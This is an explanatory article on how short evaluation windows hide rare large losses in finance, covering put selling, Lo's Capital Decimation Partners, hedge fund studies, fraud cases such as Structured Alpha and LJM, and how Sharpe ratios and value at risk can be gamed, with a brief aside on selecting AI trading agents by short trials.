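# Short Evaluation Windows and Hidden Tail Risk in Finance, Trading and AI Agents

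## Why a short record can hide a rare large loss

Tail risk is the risk of a very large loss that is very unlikely in any one period. A company that insures houses along an earthquake fault carries tail risk, and so does a trader who collects small fees for promising to cover other people's losses in a market crash. In most years both earn a steady income and look safe. Tail risk is hidden when it does not show in the record or measures that others use to judge a strategy, whether or not anyone means to hide it. This matters in finance because investors and employers usually judge strategies over a few years, while the large losses may come decades apart. The same mismatch could arise with AI agents, programs that trade or run operations with little human supervision, if people choose among them based on short trials.

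### Who judges whom, and for how long

Most people with savings have a manager invest the money for them. "Manager" here means anyone who invests or trades for others, including a trader at a bank. Rajan (2005) pointed out in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* that this puts a layer of management between the investor and the investment, and that the manager's interests can differ from the investor's. The investor cannot follow every trade, so she judges the manager by results. A bank does much the same when it sets a trader's bonus, as does a fund's board when it decides whether to keep a manager. Often the results that matter are those relative to other managers, since investors move their money towards funds that have beaten their rivals.

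An evaluation window is the period over which someone measures results before deciding on pay, promotion, funding or selection. For a bonus, it is often a year. A 1997 article in the Journal of Accountancy noted that mutual funds often report average annual returns over one, three, five or ten years. A crash-free window is one in which the rare large loss did not happen.

### Return, standard deviation, alpha and put options

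The return on an investment is its gain or loss over a period, as a percentage of the money invested. Standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average. If a fund averages 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 1%, and its returns follow the usual bell curve, about two months in three fall between a loss of 0.5% and a gain of 1.5%. Many people treat standard deviation as the measure of risk. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Fund Risk Measures Reviewed by Boards* (2022) lists it as widely used and cites its simplicity as a strength.

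Alpha is the return a strategy earns beyond what its exposure to known market risks would produce. In everyday use, it often means the amount by which a fund has beaten a benchmark such as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors pay for alpha because they take it as a sign of skill, and they could get the rest of the return cheaply by buying an index fund.

The CFA Institute's primer *Why you don’t need to learn Greek to understand investment risk* (2024) explains that risk measures are proxies calculated from historical data. It adds that alpha is more trustworthy over long periods because markets are more random in the short run. A loss that has not happened yet affects neither a historical standard deviation nor a historical alpha.

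The last term is the put option, a contract that lets its buyer sell an asset at a fixed price for a limited time. The seller collects a premium at the start and must buy the asset at the fixed price if the buyer decides to sell. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, gives the example of a put on a stock trading at $72, with a fixed price of $70 and a premium of $2.20 a share on 100 shares. If the stock ends at $75, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller keeps $220. If it ends at $60, the seller has to pay $70 a share for shares worth $60 and loses $780 after counting the premium. If the shares became worthless, the seller would lose $6,780, about 31 times the premium.

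Rajan (2005), in the speech *The Greenspan Era*, gave an example similar to selling a put, in which a manager sells guarantees against a borrower's default. The manager collects premiums without making the portfolio more volatile, and seems to beat the comparison group until the borrower defaults. Rajan thought tail risks were the easiest risks to conceal when managers report periodically.

### A losing strategy that usually looks good

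A hypothetical strategy earns 0.5% on average in an ordinary month, with a standard deviation of 1%. In one month out of a hundred, on average, it loses 60%. This crash is equally likely every month, and the ordinary months give no warning of it.

Over a typical hundred months, the ninety-nine ordinary months add up to a gain of 49.5% and the one crash loses 60%, so the expected return is about −0.1% a month. Compounding makes the loss larger than this average suggests, and $100 left in the strategy for those hundred months ends up as roughly $66.

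The investor does not know these numbers, though. She sees only the results from a limited window of time. If the chance of a crash in any month is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* months without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 0.99^*n* here.

| Evaluation window | Chance that it is crash-free | Average value of $100 if crash-free | Average value of $100 over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
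| 12 months | 89% | $106 | $99 |
| 36 months | 70% | $120 | $96 |
| 60 months | 55% | $135 | $94 |
| 120 months | 30% | $182 | $88 |

The chance that a crash has occurred reaches 50% after 69 months, nearly six years. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives a similar figure for a hypothetical fund with a 10% chance of disaster each year, which has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one.

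So after three years, about seven in ten managers running this strategy have a good record. They have earned around 6% a year on average, few of them have had a losing year, they score well on the usual performance measures, and most have received any yearly bonus in all three years.

Suppose other managers run a sound strategy that averages 0.3% a month, with the same standard deviation of 1% and no crash. The sound strategy is better by about 0.4 percentage points a month. Yet if an investor compares one manager of each kind on three-year returns, the losing strategy comes out ahead about 56% of the time, assuming that returns in ordinary months are normally distributed and the two managers' results are independent. The mistake is much more likely when she picks from a large group. If half the managers run each strategy and she hires from the top tenth by three-year return, about 85% of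 her choices will be running the losing strategy. The managers who have already crashed are at the bottom of the ranking, so she doesn't hire them. Those who have not crashed yet beat the sound managers on average, because they earn an extra 0.2% a month for a risk that has not materialised.

Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that companies with hidden risks tend to outperform others in small samples, because when most outcomes are mildly good and a few are terrible, most outcomes lie above the true average. For one skewed distribution with a very heavy tail of losses, they find that more than 90% of observations are above the true mean. In the running example, about 72% of single months are.

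Good records also attract money. In data on American mutual funds from Rajan's speech, good returns drew in much more money than poor returns drove out, so the crash tends to hit a fund when it is large. Suppose the strategy grows from $100 million to $120 million over three years without a crash, and investors then add $400 million. If the crash comes the next month, the strategy loses $312 million, more than fifteen times the $20 million it had earned.

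The calculation so far assumes that managers crash independently, which makes the evaluator's job look easier than it may be. Under that assumption, a 70% chance of surviving three years means that about 30 managers in a group of 100 would have crashed by then, and an alert investor might ask why. If all 100 have sold protection against the same market fall, there is a 70% chance that none of them has crashed, which leaves the investor no failures to learn from. Rajan worried about something like this, because managers who fear falling behind their peers have reason to hold what their peers hold.

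### How long a clean record would have to be

A crash-free window is still some evidence that a fund is safe. Suppose an investor thinks a fund is equally likely to have the 1-in-100 monthly crash risk or no crash risk at all, and ordinary months look the same either way. Three years without a crash should raise her confidence that the fund is safe from 50% to 59%, and ten years should raise it to 77%.

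Medical researchers have the same difficulty when drug trials show no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical methods paper, warns that observing no harm does not show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends the "rule of three", which says that if an event has not occurred in *n* observations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. For 36 months without a crash, that is 3/36, or roughly 8% a month. A fund with that risk would crash about once a year, so the record rules out very little.

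The strategy in the example breaks even when the crash probability is about 0.83% a month. By the same rule, an investor would need about 360 months, or thirty years, without a crash to get the upper limit below that. This assumes that she knows how large the loss would be and that the crash probability has stayed the same. Few managers have records that long, and hardly any investors wait that long before hiring one.

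### Cheats, sincere managers and selection

Only some managers who hide tail risk are frauds. Foster and Young define a "con artist" as a fund manager who knows he cannot earn excess returns but tries to fool his investors into thinking he can, and an "unskilled manager" as one who wrongly believes he can. They argue that, under the usual fees, both do best with strategies that expose investors to a small probability of a large loss, so investors suffer either way. Taleb and Sandis likewise write of "voluntary and involuntary risk hiding".

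In the running example, the involuntary kind would arise if a manager sincerely believed that the chance of a crash in any month was one in a thousand, when it was really one in a hundred. She would then expect the strategy to earn about 0.44% a month, which is excellent, and might well invest her own savings in it. Three years without a crash have a 96% probability if she is right and a 70% probability if she is wrong, so such a record would give her little reason to reconsider. A cheat who knew the true odds and made the same trades would have the same monthly returns, so nobody could tell the two apart from the record.

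Experiments provide evidence that people make this kind of mistake. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews studies in which people choose between gambles after either reading the odds or sampling the outcomes. One choice is between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people take the sure loss when told the odds, but most take the gamble when they have to learn the odds from experience, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. The effect is strongest when experience is short, since a small sample often contains no rare event at all. It can also reverse, because people who have suffered a bad loss sometimes become too cautious. These are mostly laboratory choices, and they do not show how many professional managers misjudge their tail risk. But they do make it plausible that a manager could sincerely underestimate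 hers, and years of good returns would make the mistake harder for her to notice.

Hidden tail risk can also build up when no one holds a false belief about any particular trade. Suppose a hundred managers each try a different method in good faith, and a few of the methods carry the risk of a rare crash that no one has thought about. If their employer tries to select for skill by keeping only the best performers every three years, the crash-prone methods will make up a growing share of those that remain, as long as no crash occurs.

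The definition of hidden tail risk leaves out intent because intent does not change the size of the loss or how the record looks beforehand. Intent still matters for blame, and usually for the law.

### Bad luck and open bets

Many large losses have nothing to do with hidden tail risk. The sound strategy above, which averages 0.3% a month, will lose money in about one year out of seven through ordinary bad luck. Its earlier returns already included similar losing months, and anyone who had looked at the standard deviation could have expected such a year eventually. The 60% loss is different because it lies about sixty standard deviations from an ordinary month, so no one could have anticipated it from the ordinary months alone.

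Whether a tail risk is hidden depends on who is looking and what they can see. A client who sees only twelve monthly returns may miss a put seller's exposure that would be obvious to a colleague who sees the contracts. Even a large risk isn't hidden from investors who know about it. A manager who puts half the fund into one small drug company before a trial result may lose most of that money overnight, but investors who know about the position can decide whether they want it. The earthquake insurer's shareholders likewise know what an earthquake would do.

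Taking on tail risk can be profitable if the premium is high enough. Had the strategy in the example earned 0.7% in ordinary months instead of 0.5%, it would have made money on average, even after counting the crash, and some investors might reasonably have accepted the risk. It would break even at about 0.61%. With a standard deviation of 1%, an average estimated from three years of ordinary months has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, so even an investor who knew the probability and size of the crash would struggle to tell from the record whether the premium was high enough to cover it.

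## How steady gains are bought with exposure to rare losses

Anyone with a brokerage account can produce returns like those of the hypothetical strategy above, with small gains in most months and a huge loss in a few. The simplest way is to sell put options on a stock index whose fixed price (the strike price) is well below the index's current level. Traders call these options "out of the money" because exercising them today would not pay.

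### One trade, step by step

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, worked through the trades of an imaginary fund at actual market prices. On 20 March 1992, with the S&P 500 at 411.30, the fund sold puts expiring in mid-May with a strike price of 380, 7.6% below the index. It collected a premium of $2 per unit of the index on 265,000 units, for a total of $530,000.

A month later the index had risen slightly and the same puts cost $0.50, because less time remained and a fall below 380 had become less likely. On 15 May the index was at 410.09, a little lower than when the trade began, so the puts expired worthless and the fund kept the whole premium. The seller of a put like this makes money unless the market falls by more than about 8%.

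If the index had instead dropped by 20%, to about 329, the fund would have owed nearly $51 per unit. That comes to $13.5 million, about 25 times the premium.

Whether a seller can survive such a loss depends on how much money it holds against the puts. A cautious seller would set aside the full $380 per unit, or $100.7 million, and earn about 0.5% on it over the two months. The exchange required a deposit, known as margin, of only about $7.5 million, and the fund's entire capital was $12.4 million. The fund had promised to buy about eight times as much as it could pay for, which has the same effect as borrowing, even though it had not taken out a loan.

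| S&P 500 at expiry | Change since March | Gain or loss per unit | Return with the full $100.7 million set aside | Return on the fund's $12.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 or higher | −7.6% or better | +$2.00 | +0.5% | +4% |
| 370 | −10% | −$7.83 | −2.1% | −17% |
| 350 | −15% | −$28.40 | −7.5% | −61% |
| 329 | −20% | −$48.96 | −12.9% | −105% |

In the last row, the fund owes more than it has. The S&P 500 did fall by about 20% in a single day in October 1987.

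A seller with this much leverage can be forced to take a loss even if the market never reaches the strike price. In September 1992 Lo's fund sold 2,370 puts with a strike price of 400. By mid-October the index had fallen 2.6%, to 411.73, so the puts were still out of the money. But their price had risen from $5.375 to $7, which raised the required margin from $8.3 million to $10.2 million. The fund could support only $8.1 million, so it had to cut its position by about a fifth, at a loss. When many sellers have to buy back puts at once, their buying pushes the price up further, and more of them run short of margin.

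### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo's imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, mechanically sells S&P 500 puts on each monthly expiry date. The puts have at most three months to run and a strike price about 7% below the index. The fund starts with $10 million and sells as many contracts as the Chicago Board Options Exchange's margin rules allow, assuming it must also post 66% of the margin as collateral. In the year Lo details, every $1.66 of capital therefore supports $1 of margin.

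The rule requires no forecasts or knowledge of companies. The table below shows its results when applied to market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
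| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Best month | +27.0% | +14.0% |
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |

(Lo labels the final values as total returns of 2,721.3% and 367.1%, but his yearly figures compound to these amounts as multiples of the starting sum.)

The fund made money in every calendar year, including 1994, when the index fell. Its worst months were August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its government debt, when it lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. Over the two months it lost about 31%, while the index lost 14%. An investor watching closely might have been alarmed. But the fund gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months, which more than made up the loss, and it finished 1998 up 87.3%. The investor could easily have concluded that the fund had passed its test.

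However, the index did not fall by more than 8.9% in any of the 96 months, which is only slightly more than the distance to the strike price. The record therefore contains almost no information about what a 20% fall would do. The positions are much more informative, as the first table shows.

A reader of the economics blog Econbrowser checked Lo's list of trades for 1992 and correctly found that it overstates the year's profit by about $755,000. The 1992 return should be about 39% instead of 46.9%, which would lower the final value of a $100 investment to roughly $2,580 but would not affect Lo's argument.

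Lo expected the objection that an investor could ask to see the positions, so he invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which owns no options. It holds 500 different shares, buying more of a share when its price falls and selling some when its price rises. In the one case Lo shows, the fund increased its holding more than fivefold in the week the price dropped from $40.25 to $36.50. The trades follow the formula that option dealers use to copy an option, and together they have the same result as selling a two-year put with a strike price of $25 on a share that began at $40. An investor who didn't know what to look for would not see this in a full list of holdings, and might mistake the buying for bargain hunting.

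### The same payoff without options

Carry trades are probably the most familiar strategy that resembles put selling. A manager borrows in a currency with low interest rates, for example yen at 0.25% a year, and lends in one with higher rates, such as dollars at 5%. If the exchange rate doesn't change, she earns the 4.75% difference. She loses money if the yen rises by more than that, and it tends to rise abruptly because many traders have to buy yen at the same time to repay their loans. In August 2024, according to the magazine Institutional Investor, a Japanese rate rise of 0.15 percentage points set off a massive rush out of carry trades that spread to American shares. Carry trades can also involve a single currency, like those the Swiss bank UBS ran with mortgage securities before 2008.

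Lending to risky companies has the same shape, and here the resemblance is exact. Suppose a company owes *D* and its assets turn out to be worth *V* when the debt falls due. The lender gets back *D* if the assets cover it and *V* if they do not, which can be written as

min(*V*, *D*) = *D* − max(*D* − *V*, 0).

The first term on the right is a safe loan. The second is what the seller of a put on the company's assets with a strike price of *D* owes. The extra interest that a risky borrower pays is the premium for this put. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, trace the idea to a 1974 model by the economist Robert Merton. They add that a hedge fund with many such loans resembles a seller of puts on the whole stock market, since companies tend to fail together. Selling protection against a default, as in Rajan's example, creates the same exposure without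 lending money.

Doubling the stake after each loss is a cruder method. A gambler bets $1 on a fair coin, doubles her bet whenever she loses, and stops at the first win, which always leaves her $1 ahead. With $1,023 she can afford ten bets. She loses a round only if all ten bets lose, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and costs her the full $1,023. Her expected gain is zero because the coin is fair, but she has a 91% chance of winning a hundred rounds in a row. A trader does something similar when she keeps adding to a losing position so that a small rebound will recover all her losses.

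Assets that seldom trade, such as private loans or property, fit this pattern less closely. A fund has to estimate their value, and its estimates usually lag behind. If a fund reports the average of the last three months' true returns, the standard deviation of its reported returns is about 42% too low, and a sudden fall of 15% appears as three falls of 5%. This smoothing hides ordinary ups and downs, but it does not itself create a rare large loss. The large loss comes when the fund has to sell quickly, perhaps because its investors want their money back, and buyers will pay far less than its estimates. Until then, the extra return that investors demand for holding such assets serves as the premium.

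### How closely real hedge funds resemble put sellers

Hedge funds are lightly regulated private funds that may borrow, trade options and bet on falling prices. They have long advertised returns that depend little on the stock market. Lo tested this claim on indexes of different kinds of hedge fund from January 1996 to November 1999, measuring separately how each index moved when the S&P 500 rose and when it fell. For emerging-market stock funds, a 1% rise in the S&P 500 was associated with a gain of only 0.16%, while a 1% fall was associated with a loss of 1.49%. An investor who looked only at rising markets would have thought these funds nearly independent of American shares.

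Later work made the comparison with puts directly. Jurek and Stafford report that Agarwal and Naik (2004) found exposures like those of an index put seller in many hedge fund strategies that invest in shares. Agarwal and Naik used options with strike prices only 1% from the market, which Jurek and Stafford thought might be too close to capture the real risk. Mitchell and Pulvino (2001) found the same pattern in merger arbitrage, where a fund buys shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover and waits to collect the small gap between the market price and the offer. Takeovers are more likely to collapse when the stock market is falling.

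Jurek and Stafford studied sixty quarters of returns, from 1996 to 2010, for two broad hedge fund indices. They first added back estimated fees to get the funds' returns before managers were paid. The funds looked excellent by the usual measures, with Sharpe ratios about three times that of the S&P 500 and a largest fall from a peak of about 20%, against 50% for the index. Jurek and Stafford then simulated portfolios that held cash and sold S&P 500 puts, with realistic margin requirements and trading costs, and picked those whose average return matched the hedge funds'.

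The evidence is in the timing and size of the losses, which the put-selling portfolios reproduced better than portfolios built with the standard linear methods. The match on average return is not evidence, because the portfolios were chosen to produce it. In a further test, portfolios were chosen using data up to June 2003 and then followed to the end of 2010. For hedge fund strategies related to shares, put selling again matched both risks and returns better than the linear methods.

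This considerably lowers the estimate of the funds' skill. Standard regressions implied that investors should have required only 0% to 3% a year for the risk they took, which left an alpha of 3% to 6% after fees. Jurek and Stafford calculated that an endowment with a large share of its money in hedge funds should have required 6.9% to 8.7%. That puts its alpha between −2.5% and −0.6%, which is statistically hard to distinguish from zero.

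These results are averages over many funds, so they do not show that any particular fund sold puts. A fund could also acquire this exposure through loans or takeovers without its manager thinking of it as selling puts. The estimate of the required return also depends on assumptions about how averse investors are to risk and how much of their money is in hedge funds. On the other hand, the indices probably overstate hedge fund returns, because funds that close tend to drop out and new entrants add their past returns only when those returns are good. One study that Jurek and Stafford cite found that including defunct funds lowered the average return by 4.42 percentage points a year.

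### Insurance is a useful service

Selling puts is not a problem in itself. A pension fund that cannot afford to lose a fifth of its savings may be glad to pay someone for protection. The seller will charge more than the average payout because she has to pay when her other investments are likely to be doing badly. Lo compares her to the reinsurers who cover hurricanes and earthquakes. They know the sizes and probabilities of the losses they take on, and they keep reserves to match.

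Jurek and Stafford found that investors who sold puts with a moderate share of their money earned more than the risk seemed to require, while those who committed half of it earned about what they should have for the risk. Their estimate of the excess return is at most a tenth of what several earlier studies had reported, and they note that it might disappear if sellers expect worse crashes than the model allows for. So Capital Decimation Partners may well have had a positive expected return, unlike the losing strategy in the running example. But a fund that promises to buy eight times what it can afford will eventually face a market fall that wipes it out.

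The fault lies in charging too little for the risk, hiding it, or presenting the premium as skill. Presenting it as skill harms investors even if no crash comes, because they pay high fees for returns that a simple rule could have earned. In Jurek and Stafford's data, selling puts returned 3.5 to 4 percentage points a year more than the matching hedge funds did after fees.

### Structured Alpha, 2020

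Structured Alpha was a group of 17 private funds run by Allianz Global Investors US, part of the German insurer Allianz. At its height the group held more than $11 billion, much of it from pension funds. Each fund aimed to match a benchmark such as the S&P 500 and add to that return by trading options. The managers sold options for the premiums and told investors that they also bought puts with strike prices 10% to 25% below the market to hedge against a sudden crash.

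According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, the firm charged no fixed fee. It took 30% of each fund's quarterly gains above its benchmark, once the client's account had made up any earlier losses. The managers received a share of that fee, so spending on hedges reduced their own pay. When hedges became more expensive in late 2015, chief investment officer Gregoire Tournant complained that his colleagues were spending too much on them. The Justice Department alleged in its indictment that he told them to buy cheap puts much further below the market, and enough of them to pass the risk department's stress test. From February 2018, the average strike price in one fund was often more than 40% below the market, and a put with a strike that low pays nothing at expiry if the market has fallen 30%.

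The managers then altered more than 75 risk reports before sending them to investors and consultants. The SEC (2022) alleged that in one report they changed a projected crash loss from 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting a single digit. They also changed an actual one-day loss in August 2015 from 18.26% to 9.26%. For one prospective investor, Tournant relabelled 31 of a fund's 576 positions so that options the fund had sold looked like protection it had bought. Staff who were not involved in the fraud noticed some of the changes but accepted the explanation that the managers were correcting errors. Nobody in the firm's risk or compliance departments was responsible for checking that the hedges were positioned as described in the marketing material.

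In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, the funds lost more than $7 billion in value, including $3.2 billion of investors' principal. Tournant and his co-manager Trevor Taylor had each received $13 million for 2019. Each made $51.3 million for 2016 to 2020, according to SEC figures in Financial Advisor's *Allianz Fund Managers Paydays Could Be Followed by Prison*. Nearly all of it was bonus, since their base salaries were $300,000 a year, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Desperately Seeking Alpha (and Getting Caught)*.

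The firm pleaded guilty and, with its parent, agreed to pay investors more than $5 billion in restitution. According to the SEC (2025), Tournant received 18 months of home incarceration, three years of probation and a $250,000 fine, and had to forfeit $17.6 million, about a third of his pay for those five years. Taylor received probation and forfeited $13.5 million.

### LJM, February 2018

LJM, a Chicago firm, sold out-of-the-money options on S&P 500 futures, using margin. Its clients kept asking how much they could lose. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), the firm's owner, Anthony Caine, admitted in an email that the honest answers were "ugly" and asked the chief risk officer to help produce better ones. The sales staff then told clients that the worst loss to expect in a day was 20% for the mutual fund, and said this figure came from testing the portfolio against past crises. The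 risk officer had actually doubled the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounded up. The firm's computers did run real stress tests every trading day, and on many days these showed possible losses close to or above 100%. Between February 2016 and February 2018, assets grew from about $450 million to $1.3 billion.

By late 2017, markets were so calm that option premiums had shrunk. The SEC alleged that, to keep returns up, LJM sold more puts, with strike prices closer to the market and fewer hedges, while assuring clients that its risk was unchanged. In early October, the firm's own model showed the mutual fund losing 18.6% if the S&P 500 fell by 5% and expected volatility rose by half. By 31 January, the projected loss in that scenario was 61.4%. The risk officer recommended cutting back that month, and the co-manager, Anish Parvataneni, had a plan ready. Caine refused because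 closing the positions would have meant reporting a loss for the quarter.

Over two trading days in early February, the index fell by just over 6%, and LJM's funds lost more than $1 billion, about 80% of their value. Parvataneni had earned bonuses of more than $3 million over the previous two years. Caine took more than $15 million out of the firms in 2017 and 2018, including more than $5 million after the collapse.

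The case settled in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2025* (2025). The trade publication Opalesque reported that the defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Caine and his firms had to repay about $4.6 million, including interest, and Caine had to pay a $500,000 penalty. According to the SEC's summary, the judgment also barred him for three years from managing money for anyone outside his family.

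### OptionSellers, November 2018

Bloomberg's *Founder of Stricken Hedge Fund Promoted Naked Option Selling* reports that James Cordier, founder of the Florida firm OptionSellers, recommended selling "naked" options, meaning options with no offsetting position, in a book and many articles. He told investors that the strategy could bring consistent results. In November 2018 the firm had sold calls on natural gas, according to SteadyOptions' *James Cordier Another Options Selling Firm Goes Bust*. A call gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, so the seller loses when the price rises. That loss has no limit because a price can rise indefinitely, whereas the seller of a put can lose at most the strike price because a price cannot fall below zero.

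When gas prices jumped, the broker closed about 300 client accounts whose owners had lost more than they put in. Bloomberg's *Broker Seeks $35 Million From Customers of Wiped-Out Fund Manager* reported that, according to a filing of 28 November, the broker was seeking a further $35.3 million from them. The clients knew that Cordier sold options, but probably few realized they could end up in debt.

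### Dynamic Alpha, August 2024

Full disclosure doesn't prevent the loss either. Dynamic Alpha, a $700 million fund in Seattle that traded S&P 500 options, had returned about 16% a year since its launch in May 2016 and ranked 14th in its industry survey. Institutional Investor reports that its managers had always told investors the fund would suffer if short-term volatility soared without a major fall in the market. The managers considered this highly unlikely, but it happened in August 2024, when the rush out of yen carry trades reached American markets. Before trading opened on 5 August, the gap between buying and selling prices for the fund's options, normally about $1, had widened to $180. The managers, who had a significant amount of their own money in the fund, decided to close it, and it ended the month down 40%.

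The damage depended on when an investor had joined. At 16% a year, $100 invested at launch would have grown to about $340 by July 2024, and a 40% loss would still have left about $200. Someone who joined at the start of 2024 lost more than a third of their money. The managers then opened a new version with less borrowing and a lower target return, and a large majority of investors moved into it.

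## What Sharpe ratios, value at risk and similar measures leave out

Investors usually judge a fund by dividing its returns by some measure of risk, or by asking how much it could lose in a bad month. If the evaluation window contains no crash, these measures do little to expose the losing strategy from the running example, and some make it look safer than the sound one.

### The Sharpe ratio

The economist William Sharpe proposed his ratio in 1966 to evaluate mutual funds. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, call it the dominant metric for evaluating investment skill, and people who test AI trading agents often report it too. The formula is

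Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns.

Analysts usually annualize a monthly Sharpe ratio by multiplying it by √12, about 3.46. The losing strategy averages 0.5% in ordinary months with a standard deviation of 1%, so with a risk-free rate of zero, its annual Sharpe ratio in a crash-free window is about 1.73. After three such years, its average return would be three standard errors above zero, which most statisticians would call strong evidence of a real gain.

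Counting the crash lowers the average to about −0.1% and raises the standard deviation to 6.1%, so the true annual Sharpe ratio is about −0.06. The formula works well enough here, but only once the data include the crash.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated probability over a stated period. If *L* is the loss, the 95% VaR is the smallest *v* for which

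P(*L* > *v*) ≤ 5%.

For the losing strategy, crashes account for one percentage point of that 5%, and the worst ordinary months make up the other four. The cutoff is a loss of about 1.25% a month. It would be the same if the strategy lost 30% or 90% in a crash instead of 60%, because VaR depends on how often losses exceed the cutoff, not on how large they are. The strategy's VaR also changes greatly with the chosen probability, from 1.8% at 98% to 60% at 99.5%. UBS's VaR likewise did not reflect the risk of mortgage positions the bank held before 2008.

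Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. At 95%, it averages the worst 5% of months:

(0.01 × 60% + 0.04 × 1.65%) / 0.05 ≈ 13.3%.

The 1.65% is the average loss in the ordinary months that fall in the worst 5%. Expected shortfall is the better measure, provided someone knows the true probabilities.

| Measure | Losing strategy, crash-free window | Losing strategy, true odds | Sound strategy |
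|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 0.5% | −0.1% | 0.3% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.73 | −0.06 | 1.04 |
| Monthly 95% VaR | 1.14% | 1.25% | 1.34% |
| Monthly 95% expected shortfall | 1.56% | 13.3% | 1.76% |

The losing strategy scores better than the sound one on all four measures in a window without a crash. It looks safer on VaR even when VaR is calculated with the true odds, because its higher return in ordinary months affects the cutoff more than the crash does.

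### The payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio

A second problem with the Sharpe ratio, which unlimited data would not fix, is that standard deviation counts a very good month as risk. If a return is already more than 1/*S* standard deviations above the average, where *S* is the Sharpe ratio for one period, raising it further lowers the ratio. In the ordinary months of the example, that threshold is a return of 2.5%, so a manager who earned 3% in some month would have a better ratio if she had earned slightly less.

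*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes an imaginary team of analysts who always know which half of the companies in their industry will do better over the next year. They buy those companies and bet against the rest. With American data for 1981 to 1999, they would have gained 64% a year on average and never had a losing year. Yet their Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, about twice that of Capital Decimation Partners, because their gains varied in size and the ratio counts that variation as risk.

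A manager without foresight can exploit this by selling her best outcomes. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the ideal payoff for someone who can trade options on an index at every strike price. Let *p* be the true probability of some outcome for the index, and let *q* be the probability implied by what the market charges for a dollar paid only in that outcome. Investors pay extra for money that arrives in a crash, so *q* is larger than *p* for bad outcomes and smaller for good ones. The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio is

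return above the risk-free rate = *m* + (*m*/*S*²) × (1 − *q*/*p*),

where *m* is the average return above the risk-free rate and *S* is the maximum Sharpe ratio. When the index does very well, *q*/*p* approaches zero and the return approaches a ceiling. When the index collapses, *q*/*p* becomes large and the manager loses heavily. She can approximate this payoff by holding the index, selling calls to give up the largest gains, and selling puts to collect the high price of crash insurance.

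In one of their examples, an index has an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, and the interest rate is 5%. The index's Sharpe ratio over one year is 0.631. Selling calls at a single strike price raises the ratio to 0.731. For each unit of the index, selling 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above the index's starting level and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below it raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. If the options are priced with the Black–Scholes formula, a manager who sold both the calls and the puts would lose about 75% of her money if the index fell 30%.

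These gains are fairly modest, and they shrink to about 1% when the period is a month instead of a year. They come from selling options at fair prices, in a calculation that counts every possible crash. The largest distortion comes from short records that include the premiums but no crash. Actual option prices also seem to have been above fair value. *Option Strategies* reports annual Sharpe ratios as high as 1.69 for selling near-maturity puts and calls together, in data from 1985 to 2002. That period includes the crash of October 1987, so the lack of a crash can't explain the whole result.

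In 1998 the hedge fund Integral Investment Management boasted that it had the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Goetzmann and colleagues, citing a press report, write that the fund had apparently sold puts on American share indices, and that its manager spoke of earning 1% to 2% a month unless the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

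Managers can also manipulate the Sharpe ratio by changing how much they borrow partway through an evaluation window. After a bad start, they can maximize the ratio by borrowing heavily, so that later returns dominate the average. Suppose a manager can achieve a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 but has lost money over the first 40% of the window. Under the formula in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, she can still reach about 0.43 for the whole window if she borrows enough.

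The information ratio applies the Sharpe ratio's formula to returns above a benchmark, so it can be manipulated in the same way. Alpha can be manipulated too. *Performance Maximization* (2011) derives the strategy that maximises alpha for a given level of risk, which is to hold the benchmark and sell options on it.

### A measure that managers cannot game on average

The same four economists proposed a remedy in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They wanted a single score that does not depend on the size of the fund and that a manager without special information cannot expect to raise by departing from the benchmark. Their measure is

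Θ = 1/[(1 − *ρ*)Δ*t*] × ln{ average over all periods of [(1 + *r*)/(1 + *r*_f)]^(1 − *ρ*) }.

Here *r* is the fund's return in a period, *r*_f is the risk-free rate, and Δ*t* is the length of the period in years (1/12 for monthly data). *ρ* measures how much investors dislike risk. The result is a continuously compounded annual return above the risk-free rate that, if certain, would be worth as much to an investor with that dislike of risk as the fund's actual returns.

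The formula removes the main ways of gaming the Sharpe ratio. A higher return always raises the score, so the manager gains nothing by selling off the gains from her best months. An extra percentage point counts for more in a bad month than in a good one, so losses on puts she has sold lower the score heavily. Each period also enters the average separately, so a bad start gives her no reason to borrow more.

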